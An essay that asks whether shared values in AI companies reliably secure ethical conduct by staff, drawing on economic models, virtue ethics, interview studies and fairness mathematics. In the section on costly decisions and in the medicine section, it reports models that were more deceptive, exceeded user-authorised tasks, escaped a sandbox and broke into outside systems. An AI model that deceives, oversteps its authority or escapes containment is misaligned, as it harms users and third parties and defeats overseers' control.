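# Do shared values in AI companies reliably secure ethical conduct by their members?

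## The question, the terms and four kinds of member

Companies that build advanced AI systems tell the public and the people they hire that shared values guide their work. These values usually include a commitment to safety and to benefiting humanity. It matters whether employees act on them, because employees decide whether a new model has been tested enough, what to tell a regulator about it, and whether to report a colleague who cut corners. Outsiders see little of how employees make these decisions.

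In autumn 2026 David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee who had helped draft the company's policy on severe risks, publicly criticized its culture. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that critics had to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws", as People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reported. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

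Regulators, customers and the public need to know whether shared values make good conduct likely enough to rely on. This question is easily confused with two other claims. The stronger one is that shared values guarantee good conduct, which is false if even one sincere employee gives way under pressure. The weaker one is that shared values make good conduct more likely than it would otherwise be, which could be true even if the effect were tiny.

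Shared values can greatly improve each employee's conduct and still leave a breach likely. Suppose that 100 employees each have the means to leak a dangerous model, and that shared values raise each one's chance of behaving well over a year from 90% to 99%. If the employees act independently, the chance that all 100 behave well that year is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a single breach can do and what other safeguards are in place.

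### Values, codes and culture

Organisational values are the aims and standards that an organisation says its members share. *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of five UK technology firms, distinguishes espoused values from enacted ones. Espoused values are those an organisation states, typically on its website and in corporate documents, while enacted values are those its decisions show. A company espouses caution by listing it on its careers page, and enacts it when managers delay a profitable launch because testers found a fault. Maile and colleagues think that espousing values is of little ethical use by itself, and they concede that researchers poorly understand how values take hold inside organisations.

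An ethics code is a written statement of the conduct that an organisation or profession expects. Codes are usually more specific than values. For example, a company that values honesty might have a code that requires staff to disclose every failed safety test to the review board. Maile and colleagues illustrate the technology industry's preference for codes with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets security and deployment standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm.

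Ethical culture means the formal and informal practices in an organisation that encourage or discourage ethical conduct. It includes promotion criteria, disciplinary rules and how people respond when a junior employee raises a problem in a meeting. Researchers distinguish it from ethical climate, which is the members' shared understanding of what is right. Members of a team who share that understanding may still lack the time or backing to act on it.

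### What the companies say their values are

Seven values appear in Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, the recruiting page of the company that makes the Claude models:

- Act for the global good
- Hold light and shade (keep both the risks and the benefits of AI in view)
- Be good to our users
- Ignite a race to the top on safety
- Do the simple thing that works
- Be helpful, honest, and harmless
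- Put the mission first

The company describes its mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* contains the same list and adds that the values guide how staff work together and the decisions they make.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a shorter list. *Develop safe, beneficial AI systems* gives the company's values as "Humanity first", "Act with humility", "Feel the AGI" and "Ship joy". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The document also lists four operating principles: "Find a way", "Creativity over control", "Update quickly" and "Intense focus". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by the company's chief executive, sets out broader commitments to democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and pledges to resist the concentration of power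 in a few hands.

Google's *Our AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Under the first, Google commits to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Under the second, it promises human oversight, testing and monitoring, which makes this part close to an ethics code.

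All three companies say their values or principles guide what they do, but none claims a guarantee. The lists mix ethical restraint with ambition. Anthropic wants its people to be "very bold", Google puts boldness first, and an OpenAI employee could cite "Find a way" to justify working around a safeguard that a colleague had put in place. Following a company's values is therefore not quite the same as acting ethically, even when the values are admirable.

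The lists of values also change. OpenAI once listed six values for its employees, including "Thoughtful" and "Collaborative". It replaced them without announcement with five, headed by "AGI focus", according to BTW Media's *OpenAI quietly updates its core values to emphasize AGI development*. In 2026, none of those five headed its list. Euronews (2026) compared Altman's principles with OpenAI's 2018 charter and found that the principles put less emphasis on AGI. The charter also declared that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Altman's principles don't include such a statement, but they keep the mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and Altman promises to be open about when, how and why they change. Someone who joined under the charter may sincerely hold values that the company has since reworded or dropped.

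OpenAI rarely uses the word "ethics" in what it publishes. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that the company posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025 and found some form of the word in 16. Forms of "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. The researchers discuss this pattern in connection with ethics washing, or signalling a commitment to ethics without acting sufficiently in line with it. Although word counts don't measure conduct, these suggest that OpenAI mainly asks its people to share a concern with safety and risk, which gives less direction on matters such as candour towards colleagues.

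### Four kinds of member

A member of a company may or may not hold its shared values, and may or may not act in line with them. These two distinctions give four kinds of member.

| | Acts in line with the values | Does not act in line with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds the values** | Sincere member | Frustrated member |
| **Does not hold them** | Opportunistic member | Concealed member |

Four people who test models before release can illustrate the four kinds of member. The sincere member believes that a model needs another month of testing, argues for it and does the work. The frustrated member believes the same but lets the launch go ahead, because the decision belongs to someone else or because the personal consequences of objecting would be too serious. The opportunistic member tests carefully to get promoted, and stops when the company begins to reward speed instead. The concealed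 member talks about safety as warmly as anyone but secretly signs off tests that never took place.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton drew up a similar grid in the late 1940s to study racial prejudice in the United States. In *Discrimination and the American Creed* (reprinted as Merton, 1976), he distinguished the national creed of equal opportunity from what individuals privately believed and how they behaved, and wrote that attitudes and behaviour "vary independently". Public figures at the time deplored a gap between creed and conduct, which Merton thought left out private belief. A company's espoused values, an employee's convictions and the employee's conduct are likewise three separate things.

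A field study from the 1930s, which Sithole (2025), in *Prejudice and discrimination*, retells, gives an idea of how far attitude and behaviour can part. The social scientist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only once did a hotel or restaurant refuse to serve them. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. More than 90% of the replies said no. (The clerk at the desk and the person who answered the letter may have been different people, so the study is weaker evidence about individuals than it first appears.)

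Merton cared about the distinction because people who behave alike may need different treatment. Some Americans believed in equality but discriminated when it was convenient. They felt guilty about it, and Merton expected that regular contact with more committed people could lead them to stop. Others were prejudiced and treated people equally only because they feared sanctions, so Merton recommended effective legal controls for them. Merton called these recommendations tentative and admitted that the data to support them did not yet exist. Applied to a company, they suggest supporting frustrated members and giving opportunistic members a reason to fear being caught.

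The two grids differ in one cell. Merton's prejudiced discriminator was open about his prejudice, a bigot "pure and unashamed", while the concealed member hides that they don't share the company's values. An employee who announced contempt for those values and then broke them would be a problem, but would be easy to find.

This is a working classification, with no estimate of how many people belong in each cell. People also move between cells. Merton thought half-hearted believers in equality could become steadfast ones, and a sincere employee can quickly become a frustrated one if a reorganisation takes away their authority to stop a launch. One person may also occupy two cells at once, for example by being sincere about honesty and opportunistic about security rules.

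### When a member complies

A simple inequality shows what can push someone from one cell to another. A member follows a norm when

v + p × s ≥ g

Here v is the weight the member gives to the value behind the norm, p is the chance that someone detects a breach, and s is the penalty if they do, so p × s is the expected penalty for a breach. The member loses g by following the norm, including any gain forgone. The units are arbitrary, but v, s and g must share them.

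Without v, the compliance condition is essentially the standard economic model of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this approach, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. The compliance condition adds v, a moral term that can differ from person to person.

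The reason to include v is that if it were zero for everybody, people would cheat whenever they could gain by cheating and nobody was watching. Merton observed that even a cynic would not call this normal, although the remark rests on common experience, not measurement. Becker, however, preferred to hold people's preferences fixed because, as a reference article at FindLaw explains, an analyst who can adjust them freely can explain away any failed prediction. Similarly, saying that an employee behaved well because of a high v explains nothing unless there is some evidence of v apart from the good behaviour.

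If p = 0.1 and s = 50, the expected penalty is 5. This example compares a member who gives the value a weight of 8 with one who gives it no weight.

| Cost of following the norm | Member with v = 8 (8 + 5 = 13) | Member with v = 0 (0 + 5 = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| g = 4 | Complies | Complies |
| g = 10 | Complies | Breaks the norm |
| g = 20 | Breaks the norm | Breaks the norm |

When g is 4, both members comply, and an onlooker cannot tell the sincere member from the opportunistic one. When g is 10, the sincere member still complies, because 13 is at least 10, but the opportunistic member does not, because 5 is less than 10. If the opportunistic member, whose v is 0, keeps professing the value while secretly breaking the norm, that member becomes a concealed one. When g is 20, the sincere member also breaks the norm and becomes a frustrated one.

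Shared values that are too weak to secure compliance on their own can still reduce the amount of policing needed. When g = 20 and the penalty is unchanged, the company would have to raise the chance of detection to 0.24 to secure compliance from the member with v = 8, and to 0.4 for the member with v = 0. Skill at concealment weakens deterrence, because a member who can cut the chance of detection to 0.02 faces an expected penalty of only 1.

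The condition is a simplification because it treats a 10% chance of losing 50 as equal to a 50% chance of losing 10. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. If they are right, a company deters more misconduct by improving detection than by making penalties harsher.

In AI companies g can be very large. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81 billion and left nearly all of its 5,300 employees millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. An employee whose objection might delay a product now has personal wealth at stake. The same article describes employees as less concerned with money than with what AI will do to the world, so v may be large as well. The outcome of a hard decision depends on which is larger at the time, and neither figure is public.

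Even a complete set of figures would show only whether a member is willing to act ethically. A safety researcher may want above all to prevent a reckless launch and still have no vote on it, whatever the value of v.

Defenders of shared values consider them the best available safeguard because rules and inspectors cannot reach most of employees' decisions. Sceptics reply that members act on these values while doing so requires little sacrifice, but that when it requires more, their conduct depends on who has the power to enforce the values and on the consequences of a breach. Others argue that a company full of sincere members can still do wrong because its conduct also depends on its structure, incentives and competitors.

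## The case that shared values are the best safeguard

Most people who regard shared values as the best safeguard would still keep rules. Maile and colleagues, for example, call regulation and governance structures important but insufficient, because values, purpose and culture drive so much of what organisations do. An engineer who notices an odd test result may be able to ignore it without anyone else finding out, so whether they investigate depends largely on whether they care about safety.

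### Rules cannot foresee every case

People who write rules can provide only for situations they have thought of. In *Corporate culture and economic theory*, Kreps (1990) based an economic account of culture on this difficulty. *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016) summarises the argument. An employment contract cannot list everything that might happen, so the employer and employee settle many details as events arise. One of them, usually the employer, has most of the authority to decide. The employee accepts this only while trusting the employer to decide fairly, and the employer has a reason to be fair because a good reputation is valuable.

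After an unforeseen event, however, managers and employees may disagree about what fairness required. If employees cannot tell whether a manager has treated them fairly, the company's reputation is of little use to them. Kreps's answer is corporate culture, by which he means general principles and the ways a company communicates them. Managers apply the principles to new cases, and their subordinates use them to check on the managers.

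Suppose an AI model starts to behave in a way that its developer's tests and rulebook don't cover. Staff who agree that users should know about dangerous faults will still have a good idea of what to do, and they will notice if their manager does something else.

Even detailed rulebooks leave the hardest decisions to people. Maile and colleagues examined a 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company has adequately shown that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold of dangerous capability. Maile and colleagues argue that such decisions go better where coworkers habitually challenge one another's ideas.

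Kreps's argument supports shared principles more clearly as a guide to conduct than as a motive for it. The employer in his theory acts fairly to protect the firm's reputation, and could do so even if v were zero in the compliance condition. Defenders of shared values have to add that people will follow a principle even when a breach would never be discovered.

Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021) tested whether principles work better than rules when circumstances change unpredictably in *Building an Equilibrium*. They divided 242 participants into buyer-seller pairs. Each round, the buyer chose a price and the seller chose a quality from 0 to 10, with higher quality costing the seller more. Participants knew that the game would change after five rounds, but not how. Before the first round, each pair had 15 minutes to chat and write a non-binding agreement.

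For example, a pair might have agreed on a quality of 10 at a price of 70. In the first phase, goods of that quality cost the seller 40 and were worth 100 to the buyer, so each side would gain 30. After the change, the same goods were worth 200 to the buyer, so under the old rule the buyer would gain 130 and the seller still only 30. A pair that had agreed to share the gains equally would know to raise the price.

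Of the 60 pairs who received no special advice, 18 agreed on a principle and 41 on a rule alone. The two groups earned similar amounts before the change, but afterwards the pairs with a principle averaged 1,752 points, against 1,348 for those with only a rule. Surprisingly, partners with a principle were no more likely to agree on what their agreement required in the new situation, but they were more willing to do whatever they thought it required.

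These pairs may simply have contained more cooperative people. To test this, the researchers prompted another 61 pairs to think about principles. More of these pairs stated a principle, and more settled on the best quality immediately after the change. But some buyers then paid less than the sellers expected, and the resulting conflicts prevented any lasting gain. Principles that people arrive at by themselves may therefore be worth more than principles they are encouraged to adopt. The experiment also measured joint profit, which is only a rough stand-in for ethical conduct.

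### Fewer incentives and less watching

Committed people may also need less pay and supervision to do good work. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) presents a mathematical model of this idea, with people in mind such as doctors committed to saving lives and researchers committed to advancing knowledge.

In the model, an employer hires someone to carry out a project. The employee chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs the employee e²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, so it can pay only a fixed wage w and a bonus b for success. Success is worth π to the employer and, beyond any pay, θ to the employee. For someone who cares only about money, θ is zero.

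The employee's expected payoff is

w + e(b + θ) − e²/2

For a small increase in effort, the employee gains b + θ per unit, where b is the bonus and θ is the employee's motivation, and loses e per unit, so the best choice is e = b + θ. A unit of motivation therefore produces the same effort as a unit of bonus, at no cost to the employer.

The employer knows how the employee will respond and chooses the bonus that maximises (b + θ)(π − b) − w. If the employee has no attractive job offers elsewhere and values success less than the employer does, the best bonus is (π − θ)/2. Effort is then (π + θ)/2. For example, if success is worth 0.6 to the employer:

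| | Employee with θ = 0 | Employee with θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Effort, or chance of success | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Employer's expected gain before the fixed wage | 0.09 | 0.16 |

A motivated employee works harder for a smaller bonus, and one who values success at least as much as the employer does needs no bonus.

Employees can also disagree about which mission is worth pursuing. Besley and Ghatak show that employers and employees who are free to choose each other will pair up by mission, because pairs who share a mission produce more for both sides to divide. An employer can also adopt a mission halfway between its own ideal and the employee's. This raises effort and lowers the bonus, but it works less well than agreement from the start.

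Besley and Ghatak think their model explains why for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profit hospitals do. Those pay differences fit the model, but they do not show that managers in non-profit hospitals behave more ethically.

The reasoning about bonuses also applies to monitoring, because under the compliance condition a member with a higher v complies even when the chance of detection is lower.

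Hiring for mission is meant to raise v across the staff. Recruiters look for applicants who care about the company's purpose, and people who don't care have less reason to apply or stay. Suppose the cost of following the norm is 10, the expected penalty is 5, and in a staff of 100, half have v = 8 and half have v = 0. The 50 people with v = 8 comply. If hiring for mission raises their share to 90%, 90 people comply, which is a large improvement, but the other 10 still break the norm.

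In the model, employers can see perfectly which applicants share the mission. Real recruiters must judge from what applicants say and do, and how well they can do this is disputed. Low pay would help by discouraging people who only want money. But the leading AI companies pay so well that people indifferent to the mission have strong reasons to apply and to sound committed.

Besley and Ghatak also point out that commitment can fade. If an employer recruits people for one mission and later pursues another, staff lose motivation, and applicants who foresee the change stay away. Besley and Ghatak suggest that trustees who protect the mission and leaders who believe in it can help prevent this. They acknowledge that even when the mission stays the same, staff united around it may resist useful change.

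Another difficulty is that θ measures how much someone wants a project to succeed. An employee may badly want an AI system to help cure diseases and still be careless about testing it. The model supports hiring for mission as a way to secure honest testing only if the employee counts honest testing as part of success.

### Character and practice

Virtue ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about what makes a good person. Its followers think that good judgement comes from traits such as honesty and courage, which people develop through practice. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) applies this to AI developers and argues that companies have relied too much on lists of principles. Breaking those principles usually has little or no consequence, and knowing about ethics does not seem to make people behave better. Hagendorff cites research in which ethics professors behaved no more ethically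 than other academics.

Hagendorff took the principles that recur in AI ethics guidelines and asked what trait would lead someone to fulfil each one without prompting. Four traits covered them all: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. An honest developer, for instance, is open about mistakes and does not hide a product's technical shortcomings, and so fulfils the principle of transparency without being told to.

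People with these traits still sometimes act badly, so Hagendorff adds two more virtues. Prudence is the ability to recognise one's own biases, including the common tendency to think oneself more ethical than others. Fortitude is the strength to act on one's convictions under pressure. A developer shows it by insisting on a trial when managers have ordered staff to release a risky product as fast as possible. In terms of the four kinds of member, fortitude can keep a sincere member from becoming a frustrated one when acting on their convictions becomes harder.

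Hagendorff considers rewards and penalties a poor substitute for character. Staff concentrate on the conduct a scheme covers and neglect the rest. They may also try to trick the scheme, or treat a fine as the price of doing what they wanted anyway. Their attitudes don't change, and some people resist simply because they dislike restrictions. Hagendorff concludes that such simple schemes are very likely to fail.

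Companies can cultivate virtue. Hagendorff recommends public commitments, discussion of fictional dilemmas, time for reflection, openness to outside critics, and managers who set a good example. Reducing stress and deadline pressure matters too, because people in a hurry tend to act before thinking.

This case is theoretical, and Hagendorff did not test the programme in an AI company. Some of the research behind it also suggests that character is fragile. Hagendorff accepts that competition, money and time pressure can override ethical concerns, and that financial constraints on managers can make virtue a lower priority. Fortitude is supposed to counter these forces, but crediting it whenever someone resists pressure explains little without independent evidence of the trait. The same difficulty arises with v. Hagendorff also sees a role for independent audits where virtue fails.

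### What employees of five technology firms said

Maile and colleagues also work in the virtue-ethics tradition. Between June 2021 and March 2022, they interviewed 30 employees of five UK-based businesses, online and for about an hour each. The businesses were a large multinational internet provider, two large software companies, a digital services provider and a small recruitment start-up. Thirteen interviewees worked in engineering and nine were senior managers or directors. The researchers had set out to study character strengths but turned to company values because the interviewees talked about them so much. This surprised the lead author, who had found in earlier work that professionals typically knew little about their own ethics codes.

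Maile and colleagues grouped what they heard into three themes, the first of which was the importance of examples. Employees learned what a value meant by watching the people around them, including colleagues with no formal authority. One interviewee praised a manager who took on an almost invisible role that held the organisation together. Another said that a self-centred newcomer would prompt remarks in the corridor about poor teamwork.

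The second theme was that stated values should describe the company as it is. One interviewee said that if it is a frantic place to work, recruits need to know that at the start. Employees found values useful when they could see them in everyday decisions and in how people treated one another in difficult periods.

The third theme was personal belief. One employee said, "you can't have a value if you don't believe in it fully". Several said that the company's values had attracted them or kept them there, and one said it would have been hard to stay if their own values hadn't matched the company's. Others thought that working at the company had changed what they cared about. If they were right, a company can raise v both through hiring and through the experience of working there.

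One interviewee, a company founder, described organisational values as "corporatey things", and another, a graduate recruit, saw little substance behind the right words. Maile and colleagues took these remarks as further evidence that values must be visible in conduct. They also suggested making values part of staff appraisals, which would strengthen the incentive to act on them, but opportunistic members would have that incentive too.

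The study shows what some employees believe makes values effective, but it is weak evidence that values improve conduct. The firms had agreed to take part, and contacts inside them helped recruit the interviewees. The researchers did not observe anyone's behaviour, and they acknowledge that interviewees may have given flattering accounts of themselves and their employers. The firms' common values were teamwork, challenging the status quo and putting customers first. A company could practise teamwork and put customers first while harming people who are neither colleagues nor customers.

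Challenging the status quo is closer to what an AI company needs, and one interviewee said that colleagues constantly questioned the firm's decisions. Another, however, had never been told to do something after objecting that it was wrong. The interviews therefore provide little evidence of how people act when following a value requires sacrifice. Maile and colleagues do not identify any of the five firms as a frontier AI company, and they finished the interviews before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

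### Two costly decisions

Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of its enacted values than its careers page is. They are also the kind of example that employees learn from, according to Maile and colleagues. Defenders of shared values can point to two such decisions from 2026.

The first was Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of its Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop these conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reported that the Pentagon cancelled the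 contract and eventually reached an agreement with OpenAI that allows AI to select and attack targets autonomously.

In March 2026 the government also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let it stop its contractors from using the company's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court struck down one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, a ruling Anthropic has challenged. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court held that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. If so, the company was penalized directly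 for its refusal.

Other motives could have produced the same decision. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic did not yet consider its AI reliable enough to avoid harming Americans. That may have been an ethical concern, but a fatal error could also have exposed the company to lawsuits and ruined its reputation. A public refusal advertised Anthropic's caution to customers and recruits. The lost contract was also small compared with the $81 billion the company raised in its November listing, although executives could not be sure in March how much the dispute would cost.

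Anthropic's leaders may also have feared losing staff if they gave in. Defenders of shared values can reasonably reply that employees who would resign over autonomous weapons would be acting on their values, so those values would have influenced the decision even if the executives only wanted to keep their engineers.

OpenAI made the second decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and that it sometimes went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1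 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, so OpenAI was holding back a commercially attractive product. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* described the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

A sceptic could credit the outcome to the tests and the bar, which resemble rules. Defenders would reply that somebody had to design honest tests, report the bad results and accept the delay. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which suggests the decision required judgement as well as a checklist.

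OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons for caution. Since July its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database, and the company was under growing scrutiny. Another incident soon after a launch could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. The model's safety faults also made it a worse product, since businesses are unlikely to want a model that misreports its own work. OpenAI had given up an October launch but could still recover much of its investment. It planned to keep refining the underlying model, and Digital Trends noted that the work could shape later versions of GPT-6.

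## The case that values need power and sanctions behind them

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The researchers cared about the risk, and the company's leaders listened. Sceptics about shared values worry about the times when leaders don't listen, because a researcher who can neither stop a launch nor appeal to someone who can is then able only to try to persuade them.

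*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) is the classic statement of this view. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or values for AI, and many had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions). Mittelstadt argued that principles influence how doctors behave only with the help of four things that AI development lacked. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) notes that many AI ethicists now agree that high-level principles have not been enough.

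### Why principles work better in medicine

Doctors have a common aim, the patient's health, and a fiduciary duty to pursue it, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. In 2019 private AI developers had no such duty to the people their systems affected. Their main duty was to shareholders, so an engineer who put the public first could act against the employer's interests. Users had to hope that developers had strong convictions or feared bad publicity, which Mittelstadt considered unacceptable. Hospitals also have to balance their budgets, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation keeps them from sacrificing patients to do so.

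OpenAI has since become a partial exception. In 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission) controlled by a nonprofit. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This resembles the duty that Mittelstadt found missing, but it applies to directors, not to the engineers and managers who make most of the decisions.

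Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, told doctors to do what they thought best for patients. Later standards gave more weight to patients' own choices, and the current code has detailed guidance for particular situations. The main codes for software engineers are short and theoretical. Better ones would be hard to write, because developers come from many disciplines and may never meet the people they harm. Nobody fully understands a large AI system, so it is also hard to say whose mistake caused a failure. An engineer told to "prevent harm" therefore has few precedents showing what that requires.

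AI companies are accumulating precedents, some of them painful. OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company concluded it should not rely on sandboxing alone and should train its most advanced models without live internet access. Medicine also revised its standards after failures, but OpenAI's new rules cover only one company rather than a whole profession.

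Doctors rarely have to work out what to do from ethical principles alone, because ethics committees, accreditation schemes and past cases have already turned those principles into everyday practice. Methods for building values into technology existed in 2019, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities. These methods also cost money, and a company that consults the people its product will affect, or puts an ethicist on the development team, may finish later than a competitor that does neither.

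Developers have more methods today, including audits, incident logs and model cards (short documents describing a model's uses and limits). OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. But Wilfley and colleagues describe a persistent gap between principles and practice, because toolkits tend to be either too general to help or too rigid to fit the case. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) likewise reports that technology companies have struggled to put AI ethics into practice.

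Mittelstadt's fourth difference was accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued and lose their licence, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually go on working. In the compliance condition, medicine adds a substantial expected penalty, p × s, to whatever weight doctors give their values. A company gave up nothing by signing up to AI principles and could improve its reputation at once. Mittelstadt also cited research suggesting that codes reduce misconduct only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture.

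Governments have since added some penalties and controls. California can penalise OpenAI for breaching its own safety framework, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring. The coalition complains that OpenAI wrote a second, weaker framework to comply with the law. The older one commits the company to working with outside evaluators, while under the newer one it only "may solicit and obtain input". In June 2026 the US government also had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to customers that officials approved, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported. These measures apply to companies and their models, whereas Mittelstadt had suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, which would put individual careers at stake.

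### Agreeing on a word but not on what to do

Mittelstadt also thought that people who endorsed the same principles agreed less than they appeared to. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, which people can sincerely and reasonably interpret in conflicting ways. The conflict may go unnoticed until someone has to apply the word to a particular case.

Suppose two engineers at an AI company both want its products to be fair. They are reviewing a tool that labels some criminal defendants as at high risk of reoffending, and judges will use the label when setting bail. The company has tested the tool on 100 people from each of two groups.

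| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffended | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 40 | 20 |
| People who did not reoffend | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 10 | 5 |

The first engineer wants to launch the tool. In group A, 40 of the 50 people with the high-risk label reoffended, which is 80%. In group B, 20 of 25 did, also 80%. The label means the same thing whichever group a defendant belongs to, so the engineer considers it fair.

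The second engineer wants to block the launch. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly labelled 10 out of 40 in group A (25%) but only 5 out of 70 in group B (about 7%). Someone in group A who did not reoffend was three and a half times as likely to get the damaging label, which this engineer considers plainly unfair.

Better engineering would not normally satisfy them both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the two standards in one equation, given here with r for the share of a group who reoffend:

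FPR = r/(1 − r) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly labels. PPV is the share of labelled people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. In the example, both groups have a PPV of 80% and an FNR of one third, so FPR has to differ because r does. The company could lower group A's FPR to 7% and keep its PPV at 80%, but the tool would then catch only about 11 of that group's 60 reoffenders instead of 40. This would create another inequality, because the tool would miss a far larger share of reoffenders in group A than in group B.

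A similar dispute arose in practice over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have met both standards. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, similarly proved that, for tools that estimate probabilities, three natural standards of fairness can all hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

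Both sides in such a dispute may be arguing in good faith. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), for instance, argues on philosophical grounds that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness, without concluding that the use of COMPAS is fair.

People also disagree about what "safe" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on which research belongs to the field. Many researchers associate AI safety with catastrophic risks from future systems, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini want it to include present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. With a month left before a launch, one employee committed to safety might test whether a model could help terrorists, while another might test whether it treats job applicants equally.

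The meaning of "safety and security" has legal consequences at OpenAI, because its directors must consider only the mission on such issues. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee responsible for them, takes a broad view and told a reporter that the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns", according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. But as of September 2026 the company had not publicly explained how it interpreted the phrase, as Not For Private Gain pointed out.

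Raising v would not settle these disagreements, because everyone involved already cares about the value. In the experiment by Gibbons and colleagues, partners who had agreed on a principle were no more likely to agree on what it required. Someone has to decide, and sceptics conclude that it matters a great deal who has that authority, though that person may still decide badly. Mittelstadt expected some disagreements of principle to persist and welcomed them as a sign that people were taking ethics seriously.

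### What gives an ethics office power

Many technology companies have set up an ethics office, a unit or committee meant to keep their work in line with ethical values. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) ask how outsiders can tell whether such an office makes any difference.

Biddle and colleagues judge ethics washing by a company's behaviour alone, whereas some other definitions refer to its intentions, which outsiders can't observe. On the behavioural definition, executives who believe everything they say about ethics can still be responsible for ethics washing. A company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not guilty of it. They leave open how large the gap between words and conduct must be, though they suggest that both its size and the harm it causes matter.

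An ethics office is merely symbolic, in their view, if it has no power within the company. They take their account of power from a 1971 theory of organisations, which sets three conditions:

- **It copes with uncertainty.** The office helps the company deal with things it cannot predict, such as how a new model will affect users or how regulators will react, and it influences decisions about them.
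- **It is hard to replace.** Its members understand both ethics and AI and can work with engineers, and the company cannot easily find such people elsewhere.
- **It is central to the work.** Other units' work depends on it, and closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main business.

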